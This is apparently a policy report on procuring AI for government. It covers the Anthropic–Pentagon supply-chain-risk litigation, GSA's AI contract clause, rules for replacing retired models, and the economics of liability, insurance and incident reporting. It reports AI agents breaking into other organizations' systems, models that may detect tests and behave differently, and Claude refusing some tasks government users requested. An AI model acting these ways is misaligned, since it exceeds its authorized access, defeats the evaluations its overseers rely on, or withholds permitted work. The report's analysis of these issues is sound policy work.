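Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws. It did not ask either court to make the Pentagon buy Claude. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures temporarily in March and permanently on August 27. According to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), she ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it. She also found that the government had denied the company a fair chance to respond and had exceeded its powers under the law it used, which concerns sabotage by an adversary.

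Lin's ruling depended partly on the government's mistake about how the technology worked. The government justified its action with a four-page memorandum by Michael, which assumed that Anthropic kept backdoor access to its models after delivery. Anthropic had no such access, and the government later abandoned the claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left a loss of "trust" as its only reason specific to Anthropic. Officials had also continued to pursue work with the company, which Lin found inconsistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur" (quoted in Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

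Under the ruling, the Pentagon can still choose another vendor by lawful means. Lawfare likewise argues that the government does not need extraordinary powers to stop using a supplier.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one. The law behind it covers anyone who may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and does not mention an adversary. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority thought Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, whatever its motive. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term and not because of Anthropic's speech, since it had kept doing business with the company through years of public advocacy on AI safety. It accepted that a quick, complete break was reasonable, and was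 skeptical that the label had done much harm to a company reportedly worth over $900 billion.

The judges in the majority had a more plausible worry than the backdoor. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that a critical defense system might "fail to engage" as expected, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The Pentagon said that Claude had refused some tasks government users requested, and the Pentagon and Anthropic had disagreed over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation. Anthropic says the government tests every model thoroughly before deploying it, but tests can miss rare refusals just as they can miss rare disasters.

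Both courts therefore had to decide how much it mattered that the government cannot see inside the model. Lin reasoned that because all such models are opaque, Anthropic's posed no special danger. But at the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", and Katsas said it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Opacity justifies treating one vendor differently only if that vendor is more likely to build in refusals or less likely to disclose them. Anthropic insisted on its limits more than some rivals did, but it announced them.

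Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in dissent that any contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a supply chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off a customer for not paying is now a supply chain risk. OpenAI's agreement raises a similar question because OpenAI can change its safeguards while the military is using the system, which Anthropic could not do. The Pentagon accepted this control but might see it as a danger in a later dispute.

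The D.C. Circuit's ruling is still in force, and military contractors may have to stop using Claude on Pentagon work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Rehearings are rare, but Morse thinks this one is likely because, since 2018, the full court has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). In the California case, the government had until late October to appeal the August judgment. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action in that case after the September ruling.

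### Was this hold-up?

The episode partly fits hold-up theory. The Pentagon asked for new terms after Anthropic had built special models for national security customers and spent 18 months getting its clearance. But the demand first arose over GenAI.mil, a new deployment, and a buyer may reasonably want different terms for a new purchase. The demand came closer to hold-up when the Pentagon threatened work Anthropic was already doing under the old limits.

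The Pentagon's threat differed from a hold-up, in which the stronger side threatens only to leave. If the Pentagon had left, Anthropic would have lost an agreement worth at most $200 million. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the designation could cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case*. The government could have used the same power against a company that had never invested in military work, so Anthropic's earlier investment explains little of the pressure.

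Hold-up theory also predicts that the two sides will settle, because a deal leaves both better off than a fight. The government and Anthropic did not settle, although each said it wanted to work with the other. Both may have been defending principles they would not trade for money, or the government may have wanted to make an example of Anthropic, as Lin found. The episode is mainly evidence about retaliation if she is right, but mainly a failed bargain if the D.C. Circuit is right. The record contains evidence of both motives, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of either.

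The Pentagon was also vulnerable because it had built Claude into its operations and needed months to replace it, and a war against Iran began the day after the announcement. Anthropic could have raised its price, but it offered to continue at nominal cost. It had a legal case to win and a reputation to protect, so other vendors might behave differently.

What other companies do next is the more useful test of the theory. The dispute did not deter the eight companies that had agreed by May to work on the Pentagon's classified networks, but their agreements do not show how much each is spending on custom work or whether it charges more for the risk. In an October court filing, 17 former national security officials predicted a narrower effect, that developers will have less reason to build safeguards if the Pentagon can punish any it dislikes, as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials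 Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports. OpenAI's insistence on keeping its own safeguards counts against that prediction, though it came months before the ruling.

The $4 million termination payment would protect the benefits agency's vendor if the agency simply changed its mind, but not if the government used its other powers. The agency cannot promise that the government will never use those powers, but following *Winstar*, it can promise to pay the same sum if any government action ends the contract without fault by the vendor. This promise should be explicit in the contract, because courts do not readily infer such promises.

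The agency should also settle which uses the vendor will allow before it spends $20 million on the build. OpenAI, for example, told the Pentagon that it would not permit high-stakes automated decisions, which could well include cutting off someone's benefits. If the agency may someday want the system to decide simple files without a caseworker, it should ask every bidder about this while it still has several to choose from.

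## Writing the rules for later changes

Public contracts that run for years often change after signing. The largest count comes from Latin America, where governments in the 1980s and 1990s gave private companies the right to run water systems, roads, ports and railways for decades. J. Luis Guasch, an economist at the World Bank, studied more than 1,000 of these concessions in *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (2004). The parties had renegotiated about 30 percent of the contracts overall, 55 percent of those in transport and 74 percent of those in water. On average, they did so only 2.2 years after the award. The company alone asked for new terms in 61 percent of cases, and the government alone in 26 percent. Prices for users rose in 62 percent of the renegotiations, and the company got permission to invest less than it had promised in 62 percent.

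Renegotiation seems to have depended on how governments chose the company. The parties renegotiated 60 percent of contracts when governments picked the bidder that offered users the lowest price, compared with 11 percent when they picked the one that offered the government the highest fee. A company can ask to raise a promised price later, but it cannot easily recover a fee it has already paid. Some of the gap may come from differences between sectors, since governments did not auction water systems and railways in the same way. The parties also renegotiated 70 percent of the contracts that specified how much the company had to invest, compared with 18 percent of those that set targets for results. This difference favors paying an AI vendor by measured accuracy.

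In 2008, Guasch, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Stéphane Straub studied 307 water and transport concessions in five countries. Companies were less likely to seek new terms if a regulator existed when the government awarded the contract, and more likely to seek them under price caps, which leave the company to absorb any rise in its costs.

Changes are expensive even when nobody behaves badly. In 2014, Patrick Bajari, Stephanie Houghton and Steven Tadelis estimated the cost from about 800 paving contracts that California's transport department awarded between 1999 and 2005. When a road needs more asphalt than planned, the contractor has to reschedule its crews, and the two sides argue about the price. Contractors expect this and raise their bids. The disruption and disputes accounted for 7.5 to 14 percent of the winning bid, much more than the extra profit contractors made from weak competition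 or private knowledge of their costs. The same share of the benefits agency's $20 million build would be $1.5 million to $2.8 million.

### Bidding low and hoping for changes

Some bidders bid low because they expect to profit from later changes. Suppose the original work would cost any vendor $20 million, including a normal profit, and the agency will later need extra work that costs $4 million to do. By then nobody else can easily do it, so the vendor expects to charge $8 million. It can bid $16 million and still make a normal profit overall, while a rival that plans to charge a fair price for the extra work bids $20 million and loses.

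If every bidder reasons this way, the agency pays $24 million, the same as it would have paid for both jobs at cost. It does worse when bidders differ, because the contract then goes to the company best at predicting changes or charging for them, skills that have little to do with reading benefit files. The agency can remove most of the temptation by asking bidders for hourly rates for extra work and adding the price of, say, 20,000 hours at those rates to each bid when it compares them.

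Like a water system, an AI service is hard to interrupt, because the agency cannot stop paying benefits while it looks for another supplier. A renegotiation after 2.2 years would also fall within the agency's three-year contract. But several of the Latin American countries had currency crises that would have disrupted almost any contract, and the operators had sunk their own money into pipes and roads, while the agency pays for its own build.

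The comparison with road building has a different weakness. Changes to a road usually come from ground conditions or mistakes in the plans, whereas an AI vendor decides when to retire a model and can pick a time that suits it. But the replacement is normally a standard product with a published price, which leaves less to dispute than unexpected rock does. AI contracts will probably change more often than concessions, and the disputes will probably be smaller if the contract already sets out how to price the replacement.

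### What the parties may change without a new competition

When a supplier wins with a low bid and then receives a generous contract change, the result is unfair to the losing bidders and expensive for the public. Procurement law therefore lets the parties adjust a contract but requires a new competition once the changes amount to a different contract. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom draw that line in different places.

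Suppose the benefits agency's vendor retires the contracted model after the first year of service and offers a stronger successor for $15 million a year instead of $12 million. Over the remaining two years, the successor would add $6 million, or about 11 percent, to the $56 million contract.

In the United States, a change has to stay within the scope of the contract that bidders originally competed for. Courts and GAO, the congressional audit body, ask whether those bidders could have expected this kind of change. They look at the type of work, the cost and the length of the contract, and apply no fixed percentage limit. In *AT&T Communications v. WilTel* (1993), GSA had hired AT&T to run a long-distance network for federal agencies and later added a faster type of line, with the capacity of 28 of the older ones. WilTel, a rival, argued that GSA should have held a new competition. A federal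 appeals court disagreed, because the original contract covered a broad range of services and had told bidders to expect improvements in technology.

By that reasoning, a stronger model that reads the same benefit files is probably within scope, especially if the solicitation mentioned upgrades, but a successor that also interviewed claimants by telephone might be outside it. The test does not cover whether $15 million is a fair price. Both parties must normally agree in writing to change a contract for commercial services, so the agency can refuse, but refusing does not restore access to the old model.

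Article 72 of Directive 2014/24 lists the changes permitted under European law. The UK has its own list in section 74 and Schedule 8 of the Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025. The table applies the main grounds for changes to the example.

| Ground for a change without a new competition | EU limit | UK limit | Does it cover the dearer successor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original contract provides for the change | No limit on value | No limit on value | Yes, if the clause is specific enough |
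| Extra services that only this supplier can sensibly provide | 50% of contract value | 50% | Doubtful, since the successor replaces a service |
| Circumstances nobody could have foreseen | 50% | 50% | No, because models retire regularly |
| A risk the buyer named in its tender notice | No such ground | 50% | Only if the supplier did not cause the retirement |
| A small change | 10%, and under about €140,000 for central government | 10%, and under about £135,000 for all such changes together | No |
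| A change that is not "substantial" | No limit on value | No limit on value | Uncertain |

The last ground depends partly on whether the change shifts the economic balance of the contract toward the supplier. Suppose the buyer agrees to pay $3 million a year more for the successor model. If the successor costs the vendor $3 million a year more to run than the old model, the balance stays the same. If it costs $1 million less, the vendor gains $4 million a year. The buyer cannot see these costs, so it cannot be sure the change is lawful. In the EU, a change is also substantial if the new terms might have let a different bidder win, and a rival that lost with an expensive, accurate model could argue that they would have.

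The British ground for changing a contract over a known risk could cover a retired model, but only if the risk materializes without any act or omission by the buyer or the supplier. A vendor that retires its own model has caused the problem itself. A reseller may not have caused it if the developer retires the model, so an agency that buys through a reseller could have more freedom to change its contract. Schedule 8 also lets defence authorities, but not other British buyers, change contracts on the ground of taking advantage of new technology.

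For most European and British buyers, it is therefore safest to write the terms for later changes into the original contract. Article 72 requires such clauses to be "clear, precise and unequivocal", and British law requires the contract to provide for the change unambiguously. A clause allowing the parties to "agree suitable terms if the model changes" would probably fail both requirements, but one that names the event, the acceptance test and the price formula should meet them. The clause should also cover reductions, including the right to pay less if the buyer expects AI prices to fall. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a Danish emergency communications system, that even a settlement shrinking a troubled contract can require a new competition.

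### How GSA's clause developed

In 2026, GSA wrote rules of this kind for its own contracts in clause 552.239-7001. The first draft to draw wide comment appeared on March 6 (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). That draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), required contractors to use "reasonable effort" to let the government run a successor model alongside the old one before discontinuing the old one. The overlap was at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Contractors also had to give 30 days' notice of planned changes to their AI systems or suppliers, and to report any change that weakened safeguards or performance within seven days of identifying it.

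Much of the criticism concerned other terms. The draft gave the government a license to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose", barred refusals based on the vendor's discretionary policies, and prohibited AI components made or controlled by foreigners. ARI, an advocacy group, warned that the "lawful use" wording would override vendors' guardrails, and noted that several civil liberties groups and the Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, had also objected. TechNet (2026), a technology trade association, argued that companies would have to maintain a "parallel, government-only product", which new AI companies could least afford. That objection also applies to requiring a vendor to keep an old model running for one customer.

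GSA's second draft, published on June 17, limited the license to the purposes of each contract and replaced the ban on foreign components with criteria for judging them, but kept the ban on policy-based refusals, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). The draft also made the rules for changes stricter. Contractors giving notice of a planned change now had to describe its drawbacks, how they had evaluated it and how they could reverse it. They also had to give 30 days' notice before retiring a model.

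Contractors objected to these deadlines at a public session in July. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, speakers called both the 30-day and the seven-day notices commercially impracticable and asked GSA to phase the clause in and adjust the prices of existing contracts. Others worried about tests with undisclosed questions, or pointed out that models may detect a test and behave differently. PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, welcomed the narrower license and also wanted a phased start.

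The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that a contractor building on another company's model cannot make the developer disclose information or change its standard terms, and should not be liable when the developer refuses. The Coalition asked for a "safe harbor" in those cases.

Civil liberties groups focused on a requirement that models follow the "unbiased AI principles" from a presidential order. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) and three other groups asked GSA to remove it. They credited GSA with dropping, in the second draft, the duty to produce outputs for all lawful purposes.

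The final text appeared on September 28 and took effect on October 19. GSA issued it as a *class deviation*, a departure from its own regulations that works as policy until GSA rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and made several concessions in response. GSA replaced the neutrality rules with a duty to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective. The clause now binds subcontractors only if they handle government data, and prime contractors must use "best efforts" to vet them. It applies when the government is buying a product in which a language model is a material feature, so it does not cover a contractor's own office use.

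| Subject | March draft | June draft | In force since October 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned material change | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice, with more detail | 30 days' notice |
| Change that weakens safeguards or performance | Notice within 7 days of identifying it | The same | The same |
| Retired model | Reasonable effort to give 30 or 15 days' overlap | 30 days' notice and a minimum overlap | Reasonable efforts to give 30 or 15 days' overlap, with looser duties if another company retires the model |
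| Government's right to suspend use | Until the contractor fixes the problem | The same | At any time |
| Contractor's share of decommissioning costs | No cap | A cap, with the percentage left blank | 25% of the affected order |
| Conflict with the vendor's own terms | The clause prevails | The clause prevails | The clause prevails |

Reactions to the final version were more favorable. In *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman said "Hallelujah" to the near-disappearance of the neutrality rules. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought that an administration with a political agenda could still read the duty of objectivity broadly. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation was similarly worried about the government's remaining right to test models for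 "unsolicited ideological content", since people disagree about what is ideological.

Contractors got less of what they wanted on timing. GSA kept both notice periods, and the clause took effect three weeks after publication. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, its central price list, in a November 6 update, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

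### What the clause gives a buyer

The notice rules matter most when a vendor retires a model. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) points out that knowing when a model will disappear does not tell a buyer whether the replacement works. The overlap period addresses this, although "reasonable efforts" is weaker than a guarantee. The overlap also shrinks in practice when a third party controls the model and retires it, because the contractor then only has to pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available.

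Zava reports that on September 30, 2026, Anthropic told developers it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 61 days later. If an integrator took a week to pass that on and the agency then tested the successor for 30 days, the agency would have 24 days left to decide and move. That is enough time to accept the successor but far too little to hire another vendor, so the current vendor can ask for almost any price up to the cost of a disrupted service. Zava also notes that OpenAI scheduled its own evaluation tools to shut down on November 30, which is another reason for an agency to keep its test files on its own computers.

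The seven-day rule for declining quality starts when the contractor identifies the problem. Anthropic could not at first reproduce the quality problems that Claude Code users reported in spring 2026, so a rule like this might not have required a notice until weeks into the decline. The agency's quarterly scoring does not depend on the vendor noticing a problem.

The clause supports that scoring by letting the government run its own automated benchmarks on the system as its staff use it, and by requiring the contractor to make best efforts to provide the tools. The government does not have to disclose its questions. This annoyed contractors, but it prevents a vendor from tuning its model to them. Keeping the questions secret is harder to defend when the government is judging ideology, because a vendor cannot fix a fault without seeing how it is defined. The June draft partly addressed this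 problem by requiring the government to explain the basis for ending a contract over the neutrality rules.

Another provision might help the buyer detect when a vendor switches models without saying so. If the system records which model handled each request, the vendor must make a summary of those records available. The log belongs to the vendor, so a dishonest vendor could falsify it, but doing so is riskier than staying silent and easier to prove in court.

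The benefits agency's right to suspend use "at any time" is of limited value because caseworkers would have to process the system's roughly 38,000 files a week themselves. An agency that depends on its vendor will rarely suspend use, but a less dependent agency can threaten to do so to get better terms, so a careful vendor will want to know whether it gets paid during a suspension. At a flat $12 million a year, each month of suspension would cost one side $1 million, and the order should state in advance which side bears that loss. A sensible rule would stop the fee when the agency's tests show a failure and continue it otherwise.

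#### Leaving with the data

The clause requires a contractor to help the government export its data in file formats that other systems can read, and bars restrictions that would seriously hinder a move to another service. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) also describes a duty to delete everything afterwards, including backups and the weights of any model fine-tuned for the government, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing.

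If the vendor deletes its copies before the new vendor has loaded the export, any table missing from the export is lost permanently. The benefits agency should therefore instruct the vendor in writing to keep its copies until the new system has correctly reproduced, say, 1,000 old cases. The agency must also keep whatever records claimants need for appeals.

#### Whose terms prevail

AI companies' standard terms usually let them change or withdraw models when they like. Without a rule on which terms take precedence, an agency could negotiate an evaluation period that the vendor's online terms then cancel. GSA's clause sits in the highest tier of the contract and overrides such terms. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the final text adds an exception for applicable law and mandatory government clauses but otherwise leaves this rule unchanged.

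The Coalition's complaint has merit here. A contract between the agency and an integrator does not bind the developer, whatever tier the clause is in. But if the agency excused the integrator whenever the developer refused to cooperate, nobody would be responsible for the result, and the integrator is the only party that chose the developer. The final text's lighter notice duty for third-party retirements is a reasonable compromise. The integrator can protect itself on price by agreeing matching terms with the developer before it bids.

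#### The 25 percent cap

If the government ends a task or delivery order (an individual purchase under a larger contract) for cause, the contractor may have to pay reasonable decommissioning costs. The March draft set no limit on this liability. The June draft allowed the charge only after the contractor had received written notice and failed to fix the problem, a change that Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes as a meaningful improvement. The final cap is 25 percent of the affected order.

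For the benefits agency, the cap depends on how it divides its purchases. If a single $56 million order covers the build and all three years, the cap is $14 million, more than twice the $6 million it would cost to change vendor. If each year of service is a separate $12 million order, the cap is $3 million, half the cost of changing. An agency that buys one year at a time to keep its freedom would give up some of this protection unless it negotiated a fixed sum.

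The cap does not help an agency whose vendor retires a model, because retirement is not a breach. The clause also does not seem to address the successor's price. The March draft has no rule on it, and none of the law firms' accounts of the later texts mentions one.

### A procedure for replacing the model

The benefits agency can fill these gaps by putting a procedure in its original solicitation, so that every bidder can take it into account. Buyers in Europe and Britain would need to include it there anyway for the change to be lawful.

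GSA's term "material change" leaves the vendor to judge which changes are material. The agency could instead list the events that start the change procedure, choosing ones that appear in any company's release records, such as a new model version, a change in default settings, or sending files to a different model. A failed quarterly test would also start the procedure, in case the vendor changed something without reporting it. After a change of settings, the agency would score a new set of files, at a cost of about $200,000. After a change of model, it would also recheck its prompts, which costs another $600,000.

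In the retest, the old and new models process the same fresh files on the agency's own installation, including dummy files with planted instructions. The successor has to meet the contract's accuracy standard on simple and hard files separately, because a better average can hide a decline where it matters. Suppose the old model gets 95 percent of simple files and 70 percent of hard files right, and the successor gets 98 and 64 percent. The successor's average is about a point higher, but it gets 24,000 more hard files wrong each year. A random sample of 360 files would contain only about 72 hard ones, so the agency needs to add more. The retest keeps the agency from relying on a vendor's claim that the successor is "stronger", which is usually based on public benchmarks.

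Retesting also costs the agency money, which the vendor has no reason to save. If the vendor replaced the model every six months, the agency would spend $4 million retesting five changes over three years. The vendor should therefore pay the $800,000 retesting cost for every change it forces after the first in any year.

**The price.** When the vendor retires a model, it has to supply a replacement that passes the retest, at no more than the fee already agreed. The replacement need not be the newest model. The cost of a given level of performance has been falling quickly, so a cheaper model that matches the old one will often exist, and the promise may cost the vendor little. If bidders see a one-in-four chance of having to absorb the extra $3 million a year for two years, they would add about $1.5 million to their bids. In return, the agency would no longer face a $6 million demand when it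 has few alternatives. The rule also removes the incentive to bid low and raise the price when the first model is retired.

The agency may still want the better model. If the $15 million successor gets 93 percent of files right instead of 90, it prevents 60,000 errors a year for an extra $3 million, or $50 each. That is about an hour of a caseworker's time, so the upgrade is worth buying if a wrong decision takes longer than that to correct, as it usually will once an appeal is involved. The accuracy standard should then rise to 93 percent. Otherwise the sliding quarterly payment would give the vendor another $720,000 a year for an improvement the agency had already bought. The advice against raising standards partway through doesn't apply here, because the vendor has been paid for the higher one.

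The agency could require six months' notice before a model is retired, with its successor available for at least the last four of those months. If a reseller can promise only what the developer promises, bidders should state the earliest date the developer might retire the proposed model, and the agency can prefer a model with a later date.

The agency should have 60 days from the start of access to accept or reject the successor. If it does neither and the successor has met the standard, the new model goes into service at the old fee. A slow agency then can't keep the vendor waiting, and it can't end up paying more by failing to respond, because any higher fee requires a signature.

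The agency can end the contract without owing the $4 million termination payment from the earlier example if no model passes by the deadline, or if the vendor will supply one only for more money. The vendor must then continue the service at the old fee for up to six months while the agency moves, using the old model if it still exists. A reseller could offer a different developer's model that passes the same test.

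If an agency needs six months to move but has only 61 days' notice and no such period, it would spend four months using a model it had rejected or without any model. A standby vendor would shorten the move considerably.

The vendor also needs protection, because otherwise the agency could use every new model as a chance to leave without paying. If the successor meets the standard at the agreed fee and the agency still leaves, the agency pays the $4 million. Both sides should know the pass mark before anyone opens the test files.

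## Deciding who pays when the system causes harm

A model can pass every retest and still leak claimants' records a week later. Accuracy is easy to write into a contract because the agency can observe it 2 million times a year, but a serious breach may happen only once in several decades. Suppose a breach would cost $200 million, or $100 for each file the agency handles in a year. Suppose also that a careful vendor has a 1 percent chance of causing one each year and a careless vendor has a 2 percent chance.

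The careless vendor would get through a three-year contract without a breach 94 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for the careful one. If the agency initially thought its vendor was equally likely to be careful or careless, three years without a breach would raise its estimate of the chance that the vendor is careful to only 51 percent. The agency would need about 149 years without a breach to be 95 percent confident that the yearly chance of a breach was below 2 percent.

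Smaller incidents are more common and so more informative, but the vendor usually sees them first and decides how to describe them. AI companies disclosed many in 2026. According to *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the legal think tank LawAI, 700 OpenAI agents hacked into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since admitted that its agents also broke into an Australian government Medicare portal. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during testing, and Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies. None of the leading labs' recently disclosed incidents caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). That is weak evidence about the next model, for the same reason that three clean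 years are.

Outsiders can find evidence when the damage reaches their own computers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that independent researchers linked an attack on RubyGems, a software registry, to OpenAI agents, partly because some packages had "oai" in their names. OpenAI says it is investigating. If the benefits agency runs the access controls itself, it will have its own log, which the vendor cannot edit, of every record the system opened.

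### What a limited loss does to care

The agency can make the vendor pay for any harm and let it decide which precautions are worthwhile, rather than trying to measure the danger itself. The economist Steven Shavell described the main weakness of this approach in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A party that can lose only a limited sum takes too little care, because it ignores any harm beyond that sum.

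Suppose the vendor could spend $1 million a year on a team that watches for intruders around the clock, which would cut the yearly chance of a breach from 2 percent to 1 percent. A vendor liable for the whole $200 million would hire the team, because doing so would reduce its expected losses by $2 million a year. If the contract capped its liability at the $12 million yearly fee, the reduction would be only $120,000, and the vendor would not hire the team. The table shows how the size of the cap affects this choice, and its last column includes the cost of the team.

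| Most the vendor would pay | Vendor's yearly saving from the team | Does it hire the team? | Expected yearly loss left to the agency and claimants | Total expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12m | $0.12m | No | $3.76m | $4.0m |
| $56m | $0.56m | No | $2.88m | $4.0m |
| $120m | $1.2m | Yes | $0.8m | $3.0m |
| $200m | $2.0m | Yes | $0 | $3.0m |

Even a liability cap equal to the $56 million contract is too low. With a cap of $120 million, the vendor would probably add about $2 million to its yearly fee, but the expected loss left to the agency and claimants would fall by about $3 million. A small integrator with $5 million in assets might accept the $120 million cap and go bankrupt rather than pay, so a high cap would not make it more careful.

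A vendor also loses business when the public learns of a breach. If those lost sales came to $88 million or more, the vendor would hire the team even under the $12 million cap. The largest AI companies might well lose that much, so a low cap is less dangerous with them than with a little-known reseller.

Some vendors disclaim liability instead of capping it. Dickinson Wright quotes one large provider's updated commercial terms, which make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. But neither a cap nor a disclaimer stops claimants from suing the vendor, because they did not sign the contract.

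The result of such a suit depends on the legal rule. Under *strict liability*, the vendor pays for any harm it causes, and under *negligence*, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell found that negligence can give a party with limited money a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does, because taking the precaution removes all its liability. In the example, the vendor would hire the team once it stood to lose $50 million under negligence, compared with $100 million under strict liability.

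That advantage depends on what claimants can prove. They have to show that the vendor owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and thereby caused a real injury, as Keith (2026) explains in *Panel*, a report on a Congressional Internet Caucus event. If claimants could prove carelessness only half the time, the vendor would need to have $100 million at stake under negligence too. If they could prove it only one time in five, the vendor would never hire the team. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, argues for strict liability for this reason, because "victims can't prove what they can't see". Even reasonable care may not remove the risk, as the lawyer Donald Hawthorne points out in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*. In the example, a careful vendor still leaves an expected loss of $2 million a year, and under negligence the agency and claimants would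 bear all of it.

If the vendor were strictly liable for every wrong decision, the agency would have less reason to make caseworkers read the files before signing. The vendor should therefore pay for harm that its own precautions could have prevented, such as a break-in on its servers, and the agency should pay for harm that its staff should have caught.

### Insurance and government indemnity

Compulsory insurance can protect victims when a vendor can't pay. A fair premium for $200 million of cover would be $4 million a year without the monitoring team and $2 million with it. If the insurer checks whether the team exists, the vendor saves $2 million a year in premiums by hiring it. If the insurer doesn't check, it has to charge $4 million either way, and the vendor has no reason to pay for the team. Policies usually require prompt notice of an incident, which encourages some reporting, although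 a vendor may not report small incidents to avoid a higher premium. Insurers have little data on AI losses for setting prices, and in late 2025 some asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

The panel that Keith covered discussed mandatory insurance modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. That law makes the operators of US nuclear plants buy about $500 million of insurance per site and share the cost of a larger accident, up to roughly $16 billion in all. Each operator may have to pay for another's accident, so they all have a reason to watch one another. The few frontier AI companies would form a much smaller pool than the owners of more than 90 reactors, but they are better placed than most government inspectors to judge one another's safeguards.

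The government can also take on the risk itself. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets defense-related agencies promise to cover a contractor's losses from "unusually hazardous or nuclear risks" beyond its insurance. The Army used the law in 1998 to protect the maker of the anthrax vaccine given to troops. The standard clause excludes losses caused by the willful misconduct or bad faith of the contractor's senior managers, but it covers ordinary carelessness. A vendor whose losses were covered from the first dollar would save nothing by hiring the monitoring team. But it would also have less reason to hide an incident the government would pay for.

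An indemnified vendor has more reason to be careful if it must pay a large first share of any loss. If the vendor paid the first $120 million and the government paid the rest, the vendor would still hire the team, and a disaster far larger than $200 million would not ruin it. The Department of Energy indemnifies its nuclear contractors but can also fine them for breaking safety rules, which restores some of the incentive the indemnity removes. The benefits agency could not offer an indemnity like this, because Public Law 85-804 requires a connection to national defense and the Antideficiency Act generally rules out open-ended promises to pay.

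### Paying for precautions instead of outcomes

Withholding part of the fee only after a breach has little effect, because the vendor will probably never lose the money. If $3 million of the yearly fee were at stake this way, the monitoring team would reduce the vendor's expected losses by only another $30,000. Tying the payment to the precaution itself works much better. Suppose an inspector visits without notice and has an even chance of noticing that the team is missing. If the agency pays $2.5 million of the fee only after a clean visit, a vendor without a team expects to lose $1.25 million, which is more than the team costs.

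Inspection is worthwhile only if it costs less than $1 million a year, the total that the team saves the two sides. It also covers only the precautions listed in the contract, so a vendor may neglect others that matter more. Shavell compared safety rules with liability in 1984 and found that rules work better when the party causing harm could not pay for it or would probably escape a lawsuit. Liability works better when that party knows much more about the risk than the regulator does. Some AI vendors meet all three conditions, which is an argument for combining rules with liability. The agency can list and inspect the few precautions that any security expert would demand, and rely on a high liability cap for the rest.

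### Getting the vendor to report

Heavy penalties can stop the agency from learning what went wrong. Suppose the vendor's staff discover that the system opened 5,000 records without permission, and the agency has a 20 percent chance of finding out on its own. If the incident costs the vendor $5 million whenever the agency learns of it, reporting costs $5 million and silence costs $1 million on average. The vendor will report only if being caught concealing the incident costs at least five times as much as reporting it, or $25 million. If all penalties are capped at $12 million, the agency could charge at most $2.4 million for a reported incident without discouraging reports.

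Kaplow and Shavell showed in 1994 that a lower charge for people who report themselves need not weaken deterrence. A one-in-five chance of paying $10 million deters a vendor as much as a certain charge of $2 million, so the government can charge a vendor that reports itself $2 million and save the cost of investigating. US aviation is more lenient. Pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within 10 days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

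Leniency does not help if the vendor never looks for violations. Jennifer Arlen pointed out in 1994 that a company may monitor itself less if it has to pay for each violation it uncovers. The agency should therefore pay for logs and monitoring regardless of what they reveal, and save its harshest penalties for missing logs and late reports.

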